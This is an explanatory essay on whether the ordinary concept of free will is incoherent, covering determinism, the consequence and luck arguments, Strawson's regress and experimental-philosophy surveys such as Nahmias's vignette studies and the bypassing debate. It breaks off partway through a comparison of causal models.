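# Is the ordinary concept of free will incoherent, and can lay moral judgment test it?

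## Free will, determinism and what it means for a concept to be incoherent

Most philosophers use "free will" to mean a kind of control over one's own choices and actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the control people need in order to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for what they do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will adds that, in everyday terms, a free action is "up to" the person who performs it. The old question is whether anyone could have such control if earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything people do. A newer question is whether the concept itself is coherent. Some critics hold that free will, as ordinary people understand it, could not exist in any universe. Defenders reply that the critics have picked a confused definition and attributed it to the public.

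In *Free Will*, the neuroscientist Sam Harris grants that philosophers have a respectable notion of free will that is possible in a fully law-governed world, but objects that this is "not the free will that most people feel they have". The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) that Harris was guessing about most people, that well-made questionnaires might prove the guess wrong, and that an early attempt suggested it was. But Dennett also called the popular notion "a mess" and wanted philosophers to repair it. Their dispute is partly about what ordinary people think, which is a factual question, and partly about whether philosophers may revise an ordinary idea and keep its name.

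### Determinism, fatalism and bypassing

Suppose that Ruth, at lunch, orders the soup and not the salad.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, a complete description of the world in 1900, joined to a complete statement of the laws, logically entails that Ruth orders the soup today. Write P for the description of the past, L for the laws and A for "Ruth orders the soup". Determinism then gives

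□((P ∧ L) → A),

where the box means "necessarily". The box covers the whole conditional. It does not follow that A is necessary taken alone, and with a different past Ruth might well have ordered the salad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability, two ideas people often confuse, because no finite being inside a world like ours could compute its future even if the laws fixed every detail. Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, since a cause might only make its effect likely. Whether determinism is true is a question for physics, and physicists and philosophers still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about it.

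Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On this view, Ruth's order could be free even though the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature already entailed it. Incompatibilism is the opposite view, that determinism would rule out free will. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political position, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, and therefore that determinism is false. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Dennett cites, just over 59% were compatibilists, 13% were libertarians, and 12% thought that determinism is true and rules out free will.

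Fatalism is the thesis that an event will happen no matter what anyone wants, tries or does. If Ruth is fated to get soup, she can ask for salad, argue with the waiter or leave for another restaurant, and she will still end up with soup. Determinism does not imply this. In a deterministic world, Ruth gets soup because she asked for it, and if she had asked for salad, she would have got salad.

Bypassing is the idea that a person's beliefs, wants and decisions make no difference to what the person does. If Ruth's were bypassed, she would have said "soup" whether or not she had craved something hot, and whatever she had decided. As Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024) explain in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, determinism does not entail bypassing either, because earlier events can cause an intention, which can then cause the action. The causal chain from 1900 to the soup includes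 Ruth's decision. Fatalism can also be true without bypassing, because a person might be fated to do something and still do it on purpose.

Both mistakes are easy to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) says that people often first respond to determinism by supposing that our choices make no difference to what happens. It therefore requires incompatibilists to give an argument that would still persuade someone who had stopped thinking like a fatalist.

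### Two abilities to do otherwise

The best candidate for such an argument starts from a remark Ruth might make on the way back to work: "I could have had the salad." She may mean that she would have ordered it if something beforehand had been different, such as her wanting something cold. That is a conditional ability to do otherwise. Or she may mean that she could have ordered it with the past and the laws of nature exactly the same, including her hunger and her train of thought. That is an unconditional ability. Determinism is compatible with the conditional ability, but everyone in the debate agrees that it rules out the unconditional one, as Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves point out in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*.

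Dennett thinks the conditional ability is the only one people care about outside philosophy. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also do 80, but only if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. If exactly the same moment were replayed, the car would do 60 every time, yet nobody would conclude that it can't do 80. To find out what a car or a golfer can do, people vary the conditions slightly and see what happens.

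Against this, incompatibilists have a good counterexample to the simplest conditional account, on which Ruth could have done otherwise if and only if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. *Compatibilism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Danielle, whose psychological condition makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so she meets the account's condition, yet she plainly could not have picked it up. The example refutes the simple account, but it does not show that the ability people care about is unconditional, since a better account might require that Danielle be able to respond to reasons for choosing the blond dog.

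It also does not show which ability ordinary speakers have in mind. In the 3:16 AM interview *questioning willusionism*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias doubted that ordinary people commit themselves to anything unconditional when they talk about choice. Nadelhoffer and colleagues expected most people to deny free will once a story made clear that only the conditional ability was left.

### Four meanings of "incoherent"

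Strictly speaking, a concept is incoherent if its requirements contradict one another. "The largest whole number" is incoherent because no such number could exist. May (2014), in *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, explains why free will can seem incoherent too. If Ruth is to choose a dish freely, she needs real options, which seems to require that determinism be false. But if her character, reasons and circumstances leave open which dish she orders, the outcome looks like luck, and to avoid that she seems to need determinism to be true. Galen Strawson also alleges a contradiction, in his regress argument that a truly responsible person would have had to create the self that does the choosing.

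People also speak of incoherence when one person's judgments conflict across cases. Someone might deny that anybody could be free in a deterministic universe and then, told about a particular thief in that universe, insist that the thief acted freely. A survey with evenly split answers may only have found two groups of people, each of them consistent. Because the split alone doesn't settle this, Knobe (2026) argues at length in *Conflicting Intuitions* that the conflict lies mostly within individuals. Even a conflict within one person may be a mistake, just as people make inconsistent errors in arithmetic although nothing is wrong with the concept of addition.

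Sometimes the problem is that one word covers several concepts, though this can be harmless, as with "bank". If "free will" has one sense that requires the unconditional ability and another that does not, then Ruth's order may be free in one sense and unfree in the other, and both concepts may be sound. May thinks this answer is too easy, because we should assume a word has one meaning until there is evidence otherwise, and wanting a philosophical problem to disappear is not evidence.

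May's proposal leads to the mildest charge, that the concept of free will doesn't settle whether free will is compatible with determinism. May argues that two factors guide ordinary use: "liberty", which is having at least two genuine options, and "ensurance", which is the action's depending in the right way on the person's mental states and surroundings. People call an act free when both seem present and unfree when both seem absent. When only one is present, the concept may not determine an answer. Ordinary choices, such as what to eat for lunch, have both, so the gap causes no trouble there. The concept of lunch has a gap too, since it doesn't determine whether a sandwich at half past four counts, but few people would call it incoherent. May does not call free will incoherent either, only liable to seem so when philosophers demand a strict definition.

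All of these differ from a concept that is coherent but false of us. "Person who has walked on Mars" contains no contradiction, conflict or gap, but it applies to nobody. If free will requires the unconditional ability and determinism is true, the concept of free will is likewise coherent but false of us, though we could have had free will under different laws. The *Arguments for Incompatibilism* entry coins the word "impossibilism" for the stronger thesis that no possible world contains free beings of our kind. Impossibilism need not rest on a contradiction, since a concept's requirements might be consistent with one another and still be impossible for creatures like us to meet.

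A discovery about physics or the brain could change the verdict that we lack free will, but not the verdict that the concept is incoherent. Harris argues that determinism would leave us without the popular kind of freedom and that chance would leave us without credit for what we do, so he is charging the concept with a contradiction that would remain whatever physicists find. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, quoted in ISSEP's online essay *free will*, calls free will a "miscast concept" resting on beliefs that "have not been borne out" or that clash with modern science. He is charging that the concept does not describe us, which better science could in principle answer.

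Latham rejects both charges with what he calls the conceptual impossibility thesis, which says that ordinary people cannot be systematically misapplying their concept of free will, given its content. If he is right, no discovery about determinism could show that the people we call free are not free.

### One respondent and three questions

Imagine a respondent, Dana, who has never studied philosophy and who answers these questions:

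1. Can a choice be free if the past and the laws of nature settled it in advance?
2. In a universe where that is true of every choice, Ruth eats a soup that she knows belongs to a colleague. Did she do it of her own free will?
3. Can a choice be free if the past and the laws left it open?

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | What the answers would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The requirements contradict one another |
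| No | Yes | Either | Dana's judgments conflict, or she has two concepts |
| Can't say | Can't say | Yes | The concept is silent about determinism |
| No | No | Yes | A coherent concept, false of us if determinism is true |
| Yes | Yes | Either | A coherent, compatibilist concept |

If Dana answers no to all three questions, she has ruled out freedom both for choices settled in advance and for choices left open, and every choice is one or the other. Her answers would support the charge of contradiction only if they came from what she takes freedom to require. She might instead have said no to the last question because she pictured a random twitch of the arm.

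If Dana says no and then yes, it helps to show her both answers together and ask whether she wants to take either back. Someone who says "the bank is steep" and "the bank is closed" feels no pressure to retract either statement, because "bank" has two meanings. If Dana does feel that pressure, either she was using one concept and contradicted herself, or she misread one of the questions. "Can't say" is just as hard to interpret, because it might reflect a gap in her concept or only a failure to understand determinism.

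### How researchers study the ordinary concept

Philosophers appeal to ordinary thought because "free" and "responsible" are everyday words tied to blame and punishment, and a theory that strays too far from their ordinary meaning may end up being about something else. The same worry drives Frank Jackson's case for consulting ordinary intuitions. Philosophers also hope to shift the burden of proof. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) observed in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* that incompatibilists often claim ordinary intuitions support them, and anyone who contradicts those intuitions has to explain why.

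The folk concept of free will is whatever guides people without philosophical training when they sort acts into free and unfree in everyday judgments. An intuition is how a case strikes someone. A belief is what the person settles on after reflection. Knobe stresses that the two can differ, since a sentence may strike a speaker as true even though the speaker concludes, after thinking about it, that it is false. An answer on a questionnaire is different from both. Dana may feel pulled both ways about Ruth and the stolen soup, but if the form offers only "yes" and "no", she has to tick one, and her answer will not record the other pull.

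Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short stories that participants read before judging the people in them. *Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, describes the usual procedure. In one standard story, a universe begins over and over again from the same conditions, with the same laws, and a man named Jim decides to rob a bank at the same moment every time. Participants answer a question to check that they have followed the story. The researchers then ask them to imagine that it is real, whether or not they think it possible, and to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree that people in it can act of their own free will. Participants who tend to agree count as evidence for natural compatibilism, the claim that most non-philosophers already think as compatibilists, while those who tend to disagree count as evidence for the opposite claim, natural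 incompatibilism. Other researchers then change the story, the questions or the participants to see whether the result holds up, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* calls "turning the dials".

We can infer participants' concept of free will from their ratings only if they understand the story as intended. A participant who thinks that Jim's decisions have no effect on what he does makes an error called bypassing, and will deny him free will for a reason that every compatibilist would accept. A participant who assumes that Jim might walk past the bank if events were replayed makes the error researchers call intrusion, which is reading indeterminism into a story meant to be deterministic. That participant will grant Jim free will, but this judgment is consistent with incompatibilism.

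## The argument that nothing could satisfy the ordinary concept

Philosophers argued that free will is impossible long before anyone ran surveys about it. Their usual argument is the dilemma that May described. If the past and the laws of nature settle what Ruth orders, she seems to have no real options, and if they don't, her order looks like luck. Showing that free will is impossible, and not just absent from our universe, requires both halves of the dilemma.

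### If the past settles the choice

Peter van Inwagen gave the first half its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) and called it the consequence argument. If determinism is true, Ruth's order is a consequence of the laws of nature and of events before she was born. She has no choice about either, so she has no choice about what follows from them.

The formal version adds one symbol, Np, which means "p is true, and Ruth has never had any choice about whether it is true". P, L and A still stand for the past, the laws and Ruth's order.

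1. □((P ∧ L) → A). Determinism implies this.
2. □(P → (L → A)). This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(P → (L → A)). Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. NP. Ruth has no choice about the world in 1900.
5. N(L → A). This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. NL. Ruth has no choice about the laws of nature.
7. NA. This follows from lines 5 and 6.

Lines 5 and 7 rely on the rule that if Ruth has no choice about p, and no choice about the fact that if p then q, then she has no choice about q. For example, if she can't help the kitchen closing at three, and can't help the fact that a closed kitchen serves no soup, then she can't help going without soup after three. But Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. Suppose Ruth leaves a coin in her purse. She has no choice about its not landing heads, since she can't make a coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. The rule, together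 with the principle behind line 3, then implies that she has no choice about the coin's landing on neither side, yet she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument with a stricter definition of "no choice".

Compatibilists mostly dispute the premises. On David Lewis's 1981 view, Ruth can't do anything that would itself break a law of nature, but she could still have ordered the salad, and if she had, the actual laws would have failed shortly beforehand. Incompatibilists find this unsatisfying, because she still orders the soup if the past and the laws are held fixed.

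Dennett objects to holding conditions fixed at all, for the reason he gave about the car. He traces the habit to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were". Austin added that further putts might confirm this. But none of them would take place in precisely those conditions. Dennett thinks the whole literature on the consequence argument repeats Austin's mistake.

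Another compatibilist reply grants the consequence argument. In his review of *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky's 2023 book against free will, John Martin Fischer distinguishes being free to do otherwise from acting freely in what one actually does. Fischer thinks moral responsibility needs only the second, so on his view Ruth could deserve blame for stealing soup even if the argument is sound. Libertarians, including van Inwagen, also accept the argument.

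### If the past leaves the choice open

The luck argument is supposed to close off the libertarians' escape:

1. If Ruth's order was undetermined, she might have ordered the salad with the same past and the same laws.
2. Everything about her up to the moment of choice, including her reasons and how carefully she weighed them, would have been the same either way.
3. So nothing about her beforehand explains why she ordered the soup and not the salad.
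4. If nothing about a person beforehand explains which of two things the person did, then which one it was is luck.
5. Nobody has the control that responsibility requires over a matter of luck.

Some indeterminism is harmless to responsibility. Dennett imagines a space pirate who will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly, using a gadget with yes and no buttons and yes and no pedals. A random quantum event decides each time whether you must use your hands or your feet. Nobody could have predicted your movements, but you saved the world by knowing the answers, and you deserve the credit. Harris (2014), in *The Marionette’s Lament*, replied that he had never denied this. His point was that if your beliefs arose at random, they would give you no basis for responsibility. He and Dennett agree on that, and neither thinks that chance could make us free.

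Libertarians need the indeterminism to lie in the choice itself, so they have to reject the fourth or fifth step. The most detailed recent attempt is Mark Balaguer's *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*. Balaguer considers people who are torn, such as someone who is offered a job they would love in a city they hate, and who must answer while the two options still seem equally good. Suppose each option has a probability of one half at that moment, and nothing further influences which one wins. The conscious decision is then the event that settles the matter. If someone objects that quantum events in the brain settled it instead, Balaguer answers that those events are parts of the decision, so both settled it, just as a baseball and its particles both broke the window.

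Balaguer's account is a good answer to the objection that an undetermined choice would be like a spasm, something that happens to the chooser. It is less successful at explaining credit and blame. If two people who are alike in every respect before they choose are torn between returning a wallet and keeping it, one could return it and the other keep it, and it is hard to see what the first did to deserve better. Balaguer claims only that nobody has shown that our brains don't work this way.

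### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, offers an argument that is meant to work whether or not determinism is true. He calls it the Basic Argument. Applied to Ruth, who has knowingly eaten a colleague's soup, it goes like this:

1. When Ruth acts for a reason, she does what she does because of the way she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
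3. To be truly responsible for the way she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had preferences and values to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also be truly responsible for those earlier preferences and values, so she must have chosen them too, in the light of still earlier ones.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

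Strawson grants that people can change themselves. Ruth might resolve to become more honest and succeed. But her wish to improve and her willpower would come from how she already was, and that traces back to genes and an upbringing she did not choose. Chance events along the way wouldn't make her responsible for how she is, since she isn't responsible for those either.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by "truly" responsible. If people have true responsibility, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for what someone did. You needn't believe in hell to understand this, and he thinks many atheists have believed in true responsibility.

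Compatibilists reject the second step. They hold that Ruth is responsible for eating the soup so long as no hypnotist, threat or compulsion made her do it, however she came to be a person who takes soup. Strawson grants that the step is false of that kind of responsibility, but says that kind couldn't make hell just. Dennett agrees, but sees no moral blemish in lacking "ultimate" responsibility, which would require us to be the original cause of ourselves, an idea he calls nonsense. He thinks people acquire ordinary responsibility gradually, the way they acquire speech. Infants have none, but children learn with help to influence their own later choices, and most become adults who can fairly take part of the credit or blame for their characters. If he is right, people can be responsible for their present character without being fully responsible for every earlier stage of it, so the regress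 doesn't start.

Some libertarians accept the second step and try to stop the regress further back. Robert Kane holds that people partly make their own characters when they struggle between duty and desire and the outcome is undetermined. Their responsibility for later actions, in his view, derives from those struggles. Strawson asks why someone whose struggles happened to go well is not merely lucky. Other libertarians posit a self that is separate from a person's character and chooses among the motives the character supplies. Strawson replies that this self, too, must decide as it does either because of the way it is or by chance.

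Balaguer's torn decisions are a possible counterexample to the first step, which Strawson takes to be beyond dispute. A torn person's character explains why they hesitate between two jobs, but not which one they take. Strawson can only reply that if their character leaves the outcome open, the outcome is luck. His argument was supposed to work without the dilemma, but against a libertarian it still needs the luck argument.

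### Impossible or only absent

Strawson says in the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?* that the impossibility of free will "can be proved with complete certainty", but that he can't really accept it himself. He thinks the idea of true responsibility has a definite content, which includes a demand nobody could meet.

*The Non-Reality of Free Will* (Richard Double, 1991) argues for incoherence without relying on a regress. Double thinks the examples and intuitions that guide our use of "free will" conflict, so no single account could respect them all. On this view, the concept has no single coherent content, and there is nothing definite for a person to have or lack. Conflicting lay judgments would fit Double's argument, whereas Strawson's would fit a public that agreed on an impossible requirement.

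Derk Pereboom thinks that free will is possible but that we almost certainly don't have it. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he argues that determinism would rule out the control people need in order to deserve blame, and that random events in the brain would not restore it. He finds no contradiction in agent causation, the idea that a being could start new causal chains without earlier events making it do so, but he thinks our best physical theories make it very unlikely that we are such beings. He calls his position hard incompatibilism. Sapolsky uses the same label for himself, although, as Fischer complains, he never argues against agent causation or most other libertarian theories.

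### What the popular critics say people mean

A Philosophy News review of *Free Will* points out that Sam Harris says the popular notion of free will "cannot be made conceptually coherent" but elsewhere writes as though it made sense and were merely false. He defines that notion by two assumptions: that each of us could have behaved differently in the past, and that we are the conscious source of our thoughts and actions.

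In his review of Harris, first posted as *Reflections on "Free Will"* (2014), Dennett cited an early survey against him, a 2005 study by Nahmias and colleagues in which 60 to 80% of participants gave answers consistent with compatibilism. Dennett thought little would follow even if Harris turned out to be right about the public. People once believed that the sun went round the earth, but when astronomers corrected them, nobody concluded that the sun did not exist.

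Harris replied within weeks. He suspected that the participants in the 2005 study hadn't understood determinism, a worry the researchers had raised themselves. He thought free will should be compared to the belief that the sun goes round us, which astronomy abolished, rather than to the sun itself. He accused Dennett of acting like someone who tells a world that believes in Atlantis that Atlantis is real and is Sicily.

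The Atlantis comparison works only if most people believe in the kind of free will Harris says is impossible, and his evidence for that is thin. He reports that the objection he hears most often is "why write books, if nobody can choose what to believe?", and infers that people think they control their beliefs in a way no causal process would allow. He concedes that some of these objectors are probably confusing determinism with fatalism. They are also a poor sample of the public, because they had heard his case and wanted to argue with it. As further evidence, he says that most people feel they are the conscious source of what they think and do. Perhaps they do, but a person can feel like the source of a decision without feeling that the decision had no earlier causes.

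The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne took Harris's side on his own website, Why Evolution Is True. He defines free will as the ability to have done more than one thing with every molecule in the universe in the same position, a definition he was still using in *Rob Henderson completely messes up when discussing free will* (2026). In *Sam Harris vs. Dan Dennett on free will* (2014), he defended this as the common view, citing religious believers and people he had met, including the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had resisted the idea that he could not have chosen otherwise. Nahmias replied in the comments that he and two colleagues had tested the prediction in Harris's book that people would see free will as an illusion once they recognised that brain scans might perfectly predict their decisions. He said the results did not support it.

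Coyne then turned to surveys in *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014), which discusses a study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues of 231 students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Most of the students thought that human decisions in our universe are not determined, and most said that people in a fully determined universe would not be fully responsible for what they did. Coyne took the first answer as belief in libertarian free will, but someone can believe that choices are undetermined without thinking that a free choice must be, just as most people believe that their house keys are made of metal without thinking that a key has to be. The second answer is evidence for incompatibilism, though Coyne noted that participants in a related study gave the opposite answer when the study described a particular man's crime.

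Two days later, in *Another paper on “folk intuitions” about free will* (2014), Coyne went through the study Dennett had cited. Most participants had said that a bank robber acted freely even though a supercomputer had deduced the robbery in advance. Coyne granted that this looked like compatibilism, but he was puzzled that many also said the robber could have chosen not to do it. He wrote that either they hadn't grasped determinism or they had Dennett's conditional ability in mind, and he thought them too unsophisticated for the second. But Dennett's car example suggests that the conditional reading takes no sophistication.

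By 2023, in *Sapolsky’s free will book out this fall*, Coyne was citing "surveys in four countries" as showing that most people accept libertarian free will. Even if they do, that supports the charge that their concept is false of us, rather than Harris's charge that it is incoherent. Students who think that we live in an undetermined universe and are responsible in it believe that their concept applies to us, and they may be wrong. To call the concept incoherent, a critic has to add the luck argument, which a survey of people's beliefs about physics can't establish.

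### Whether people ask to have made themselves

Sapolsky sets the requirement higher than Coyne does. In *Determined* he writes that free will can exist only if neurons act completely uninfluenced by "all the uncontrollable factors that came before". Even an undetermined choice would fail this test if anything in the person's past had influenced it slightly. Balaguer points out that on this definition it would be a contradiction to say that your mother's advice influenced you but that you chose freely, and it plainly isn't a contradiction.

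Sapolsky doesn't really attribute this definition to the public. In an interview that Coyne reproduced in *Robert Sapolsky gets interviewed about his new book on free will* (2023), he said that most people who think they are seeing free will mean that somebody intended to do what they did. He called their definition "completely useless" because it leaves out where the intention came from.

Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, tested Sapolsky's requirement on 197 Americans. About 92% agreed that people can choose films of their own free will without complete control over their taste in films, and 79% said that people with a gene that slightly raises their chance of graduating from college have free will. Participants didn't simply grant free will to everyone, since 77% denied it to a man whom scientists had used a drug and a brain implant to force to keep a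 dropped banknote. The study is strong evidence against Sapolsky's definition as an account of ordinary usage. It provides little evidence about determinism, because a gene that makes graduation 5% more likely doesn't determine whether someone graduates.

Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, answered that lay intuitions are a poor guide, since many people in the 17th century found slavery acceptable. He accepted that most of us can usually choose the ice cream we want without coercion, and that this fits the layperson's conventional sense of free will. But he said that what matters for judging lives is how each of us became someone who wants chocolate, and that nobody is free in becoming that person. His argument is close to Strawson's, but he offers it as a correction to ordinary thought, whereas Strawson claims to describe what ordinary people already suppose.

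Strawson's evidence for that claim comes largely from teaching. His argument convinced almost every student he discussed it with, and only two rejected it in fifteen years. But students who accept a premise in class may only find it hard to deny once someone has stated it. They may not have relied on it when they blamed a flatmate the week before. Strawson partly concedes this when he writes that ordinary thought is "ready to move this way under pressure".

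Strawson also describes someone who goes out to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note and meets a person with a charity tin on the steps of the shop. What to do next seems entirely up to the buyer, and Strawson concedes that many people think this awareness of facing a choice is enough for full responsibility, whatever formed their characters. He thinks they are mistaken. But if this tendency helps determine what people mean by responsibility, it is evidence against his second step, and he can't use that step to dismiss it. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, similarly argues that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it, which leaves the Basic Argument unpersuasive.

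The dilemma about Ruth's lunch also depends, though less openly, on the demand that people create their own characters. Suppose an ordinary speaker would call Balaguer's torn job-seeker free and responsible. That speaker wants a choice that the past leaves open and that the person makes, and those two requirements are consistent. A critic can get a contradiction by adding that the person's earlier character must settle the choice. But it is hard to see why anyone who accepted that would also insist that the past leave the choice open, unless they worried that the character itself came from something outside the person. Only people who had created their own characters could escape that worry. Surveys on ultimate sourcehood try to measure whether ordinary speakers have it. If most don't, the proof that nobody can create themselves doesn't count against their concept of free will.

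## The argument that most people are already compatibilists

Until 2005, philosophers on both sides of the debate claimed that ordinary people agreed with them, but nobody had tested this. Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. Dennett wrote that when ordinary people hold someone responsible, they don't care whether that person could have done otherwise. If most people are compatibilists, the first half of the critics' dilemma fails, because a determined choice could be free in the ordinary sense. It then wouldn't matter much that an undetermined choice looks like luck.

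### Jeremy, the twins and Jill

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, turned Kane's claim into a prediction that a survey could refute. If most people are natural incompatibilists, most people who read about a deterministic world should say that nobody in it acts freely or deserves blame. The four researchers, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, gave stories to students at Florida State University who had never taken a college philosophy course. They kept the word "determinism" out of the stories because students in earlier surveys had defined it with phrases such as "the lack of free will".

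In the first story, Supercomputer, a machine has complete information about the laws of nature and the state of the world in 2150. It deduces from this that Jeremy Hall, who will not be born for another twenty years, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Most students thought such a machine was impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose that it existed. 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In a separate group, 83% said that he was morally blameworthy.

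These percentages come from small groups, 16 students out of 21 and 15 out of 18. With 21 answers, the true share could plausibly lie between 55% and 89%. The consistency across surveys is more impressive. In nearly every pilot survey, between 70% and 85% of students called Jeremy free or responsible. Most also said that he acted freely when he saved a child from a fire or went jogging, which makes it unlikely that they called him free in the robbery case only because they wanted to blame him.

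The researchers asked other students whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. Yes answers made up 67% for the robbery, but only 38% for the rescue and 43% for the jog. Most students thought the rescue and the jog were free, so some people apparently don't think a free act requires the ability to choose otherwise.

A weakness of Supercomputer is that it presents determinism through a prediction. As Inarimori and colleagues point out, people may suppose that a computer could forecast human behaviour perfectly even in an undetermined universe. Religious students may also have been used to the idea that God foresees choices without settling them. So Nahmias and colleagues wrote a second story without predictions. Identical twins, Fred and Barney, grow up in different adoptive families, in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred's selfish family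 has caused him to value money above all else, and Barney's kind family has caused him to value honesty. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000. After deliberating, Fred keeps his and Barney returns his, but each would have done the opposite if he had grown up in the other's home. Of 34 students, 26 said that both twins acted of their own free will.

This story also has a gap, because it describes genes and environment as *completely* causing the twins' values, but describes the values only as causing what the twins do with the wallets. A reader could leave a little room for choice between their values and their actions. The third story, Rollback, which Nahmias and colleagues published in 2006, closes that gap. It uses the same endlessly restarting universe as the story of Jim and the bank, and a woman named Jill decides every time to steal a necklace.

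| Story | Acted of own free will | Deserved blame or praise |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |

In pilot surveys, the students almost unanimously denied that someone whose brain another person had manipulated was free or responsible. So they seem to have distinguished between being caused to act and being controlled by someone else.

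The researchers concluded only that incompatibilism isn't the intuitive view, so incompatibilists have to argue for it. They did not claim that the students held a compatibilist theory. In their view, incompatibilists need the support of intuition more than compatibilists do, because under an incompatibilist theory more has to be true of the world before anyone counts as free. They also raised a possibility that would suit libertarians: people may want an undetermined kind of freedom but settle for a lesser kind when a story rules that out. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish a student who thinks Jeremy has free will in full from one who thinks he has the best kind available in his universe.

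### The bypassing hypothesis

Between a fifth and a third of the students denied that the people in these stories acted freely. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe later got a large majority to deny responsibility by asking about people in general in a fully caused universe instead of one particular wrongdoer. Anyone who thinks most people are compatibilists has to explain these answers.

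Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, proposed that most participants who deny free will under determinism do so because of the bypassing error. They read that earlier events completely cause everything people do, infer that beliefs, wants and decisions make no difference, and deny free will because of that inference, not because of determinism itself.

To test the idea, Nahmias invented the Ertans, who live on another planet and behave much as we do. Some students read that Ertan neuroscientists had traced every decision to chemical reactions and neural processes, which genes and environment completely cause. Others read that Ertan psychologists had traced every decision to thoughts, desires and plans, which genes and upbringing completely cause. Both versions are deterministic, so someone who objects to determinism itself should deny free will in both. But 72%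 of those who read the psychological version said that Ertans can act of their own free will, against 18% of those who read the neural one. When asked about credit and blame, 77% of those who read the psychological version said that Ertans deserve them, against 19% of those who read the neural one.

The difference is too large to ignore even with only 49 students. Nahmias mentions another possible explanation for it, that readers of the psychological version may have assumed that the Ertans freely choose their thoughts. About a third of the students who read the neural version were excluded because they failed the comprehension check, and three quarters of these had said that Ertans are free. Several explained that we are free and that brain chemistry therefore can't account for everything we do. These students kept their belief in freedom by rejecting the story, so they must have seen a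 conflict between the story and freedom.

In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) asked participants directly about bypassing. Each participant read a deterministic story and rated seven statements on a six-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings into two scores.

| Freedom score | Bypassing score |
|---|---|
| A person can be fully morally responsible | A person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing |
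| A person can have free will | What a person wants has no such effect |
| A person deserves blame for the bad things they do | What a person believes has no such effect |
| | A person has no control over what they do |

Among 249 participants, the correlation between the two scores was −0.73. Most people who denied free will and responsibility also said that wants, beliefs and decisions have no effect. The statement about control is a poor measure, since an incompatibilist who understood the story might agree with it. But Björnsson's *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* repeated the study without that statement and still found a correlation of −0.63.

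In a second study, Murray and Nahmias reworded the stories to block the misreading. They told participants that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions, although earlier events always cause those states in turn. Among participants who read Nichols and Knobe's description and answered about people in general, the share who made the bypassing error fell from 66% to 49%, and freedom scores rose.

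### Which judgment comes first

Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, accept the correlation but reverse the explanation. They argue that people first conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe has free will, and this leads them to agree that decisions have no effect. They begin by noting that if people confuse determinism with bypassing, they should make the same mistake about everything. But participants in other studies did not think that determinism stops a computer's programs from affecting what it does, or emotions from affecting facial expressions.

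Let W stand for the kind of world in the story, deterministic or not, B for the bypassing score and F for the freedom score. The rival accounts are two chains:

- bypassing first: W → B → F
- freedom first: W → F → B

Murray and Nahmias had supported the first chain with mediation analysis, which checks whether W still helps to predict F after accounting for B. The method assumes a causal direction between B and F, so it can't establish that direction. When they later ran the analysis with the direction reversed, the second chain also passed.

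Rose and Nichols turned to structural equation modelling, which works out the pattern of correlations that each chain implies and compares it with the data. In a chain with linear effects, the correlation between the two ends equals the product of the correlations along the links. Writing r for a correlation, the chains make different predictions:

- bypassing first: r(W,F) = r(W,B) × r(B,F)
- freedom first: r(W,B) = r(W,F) × r(B,F)

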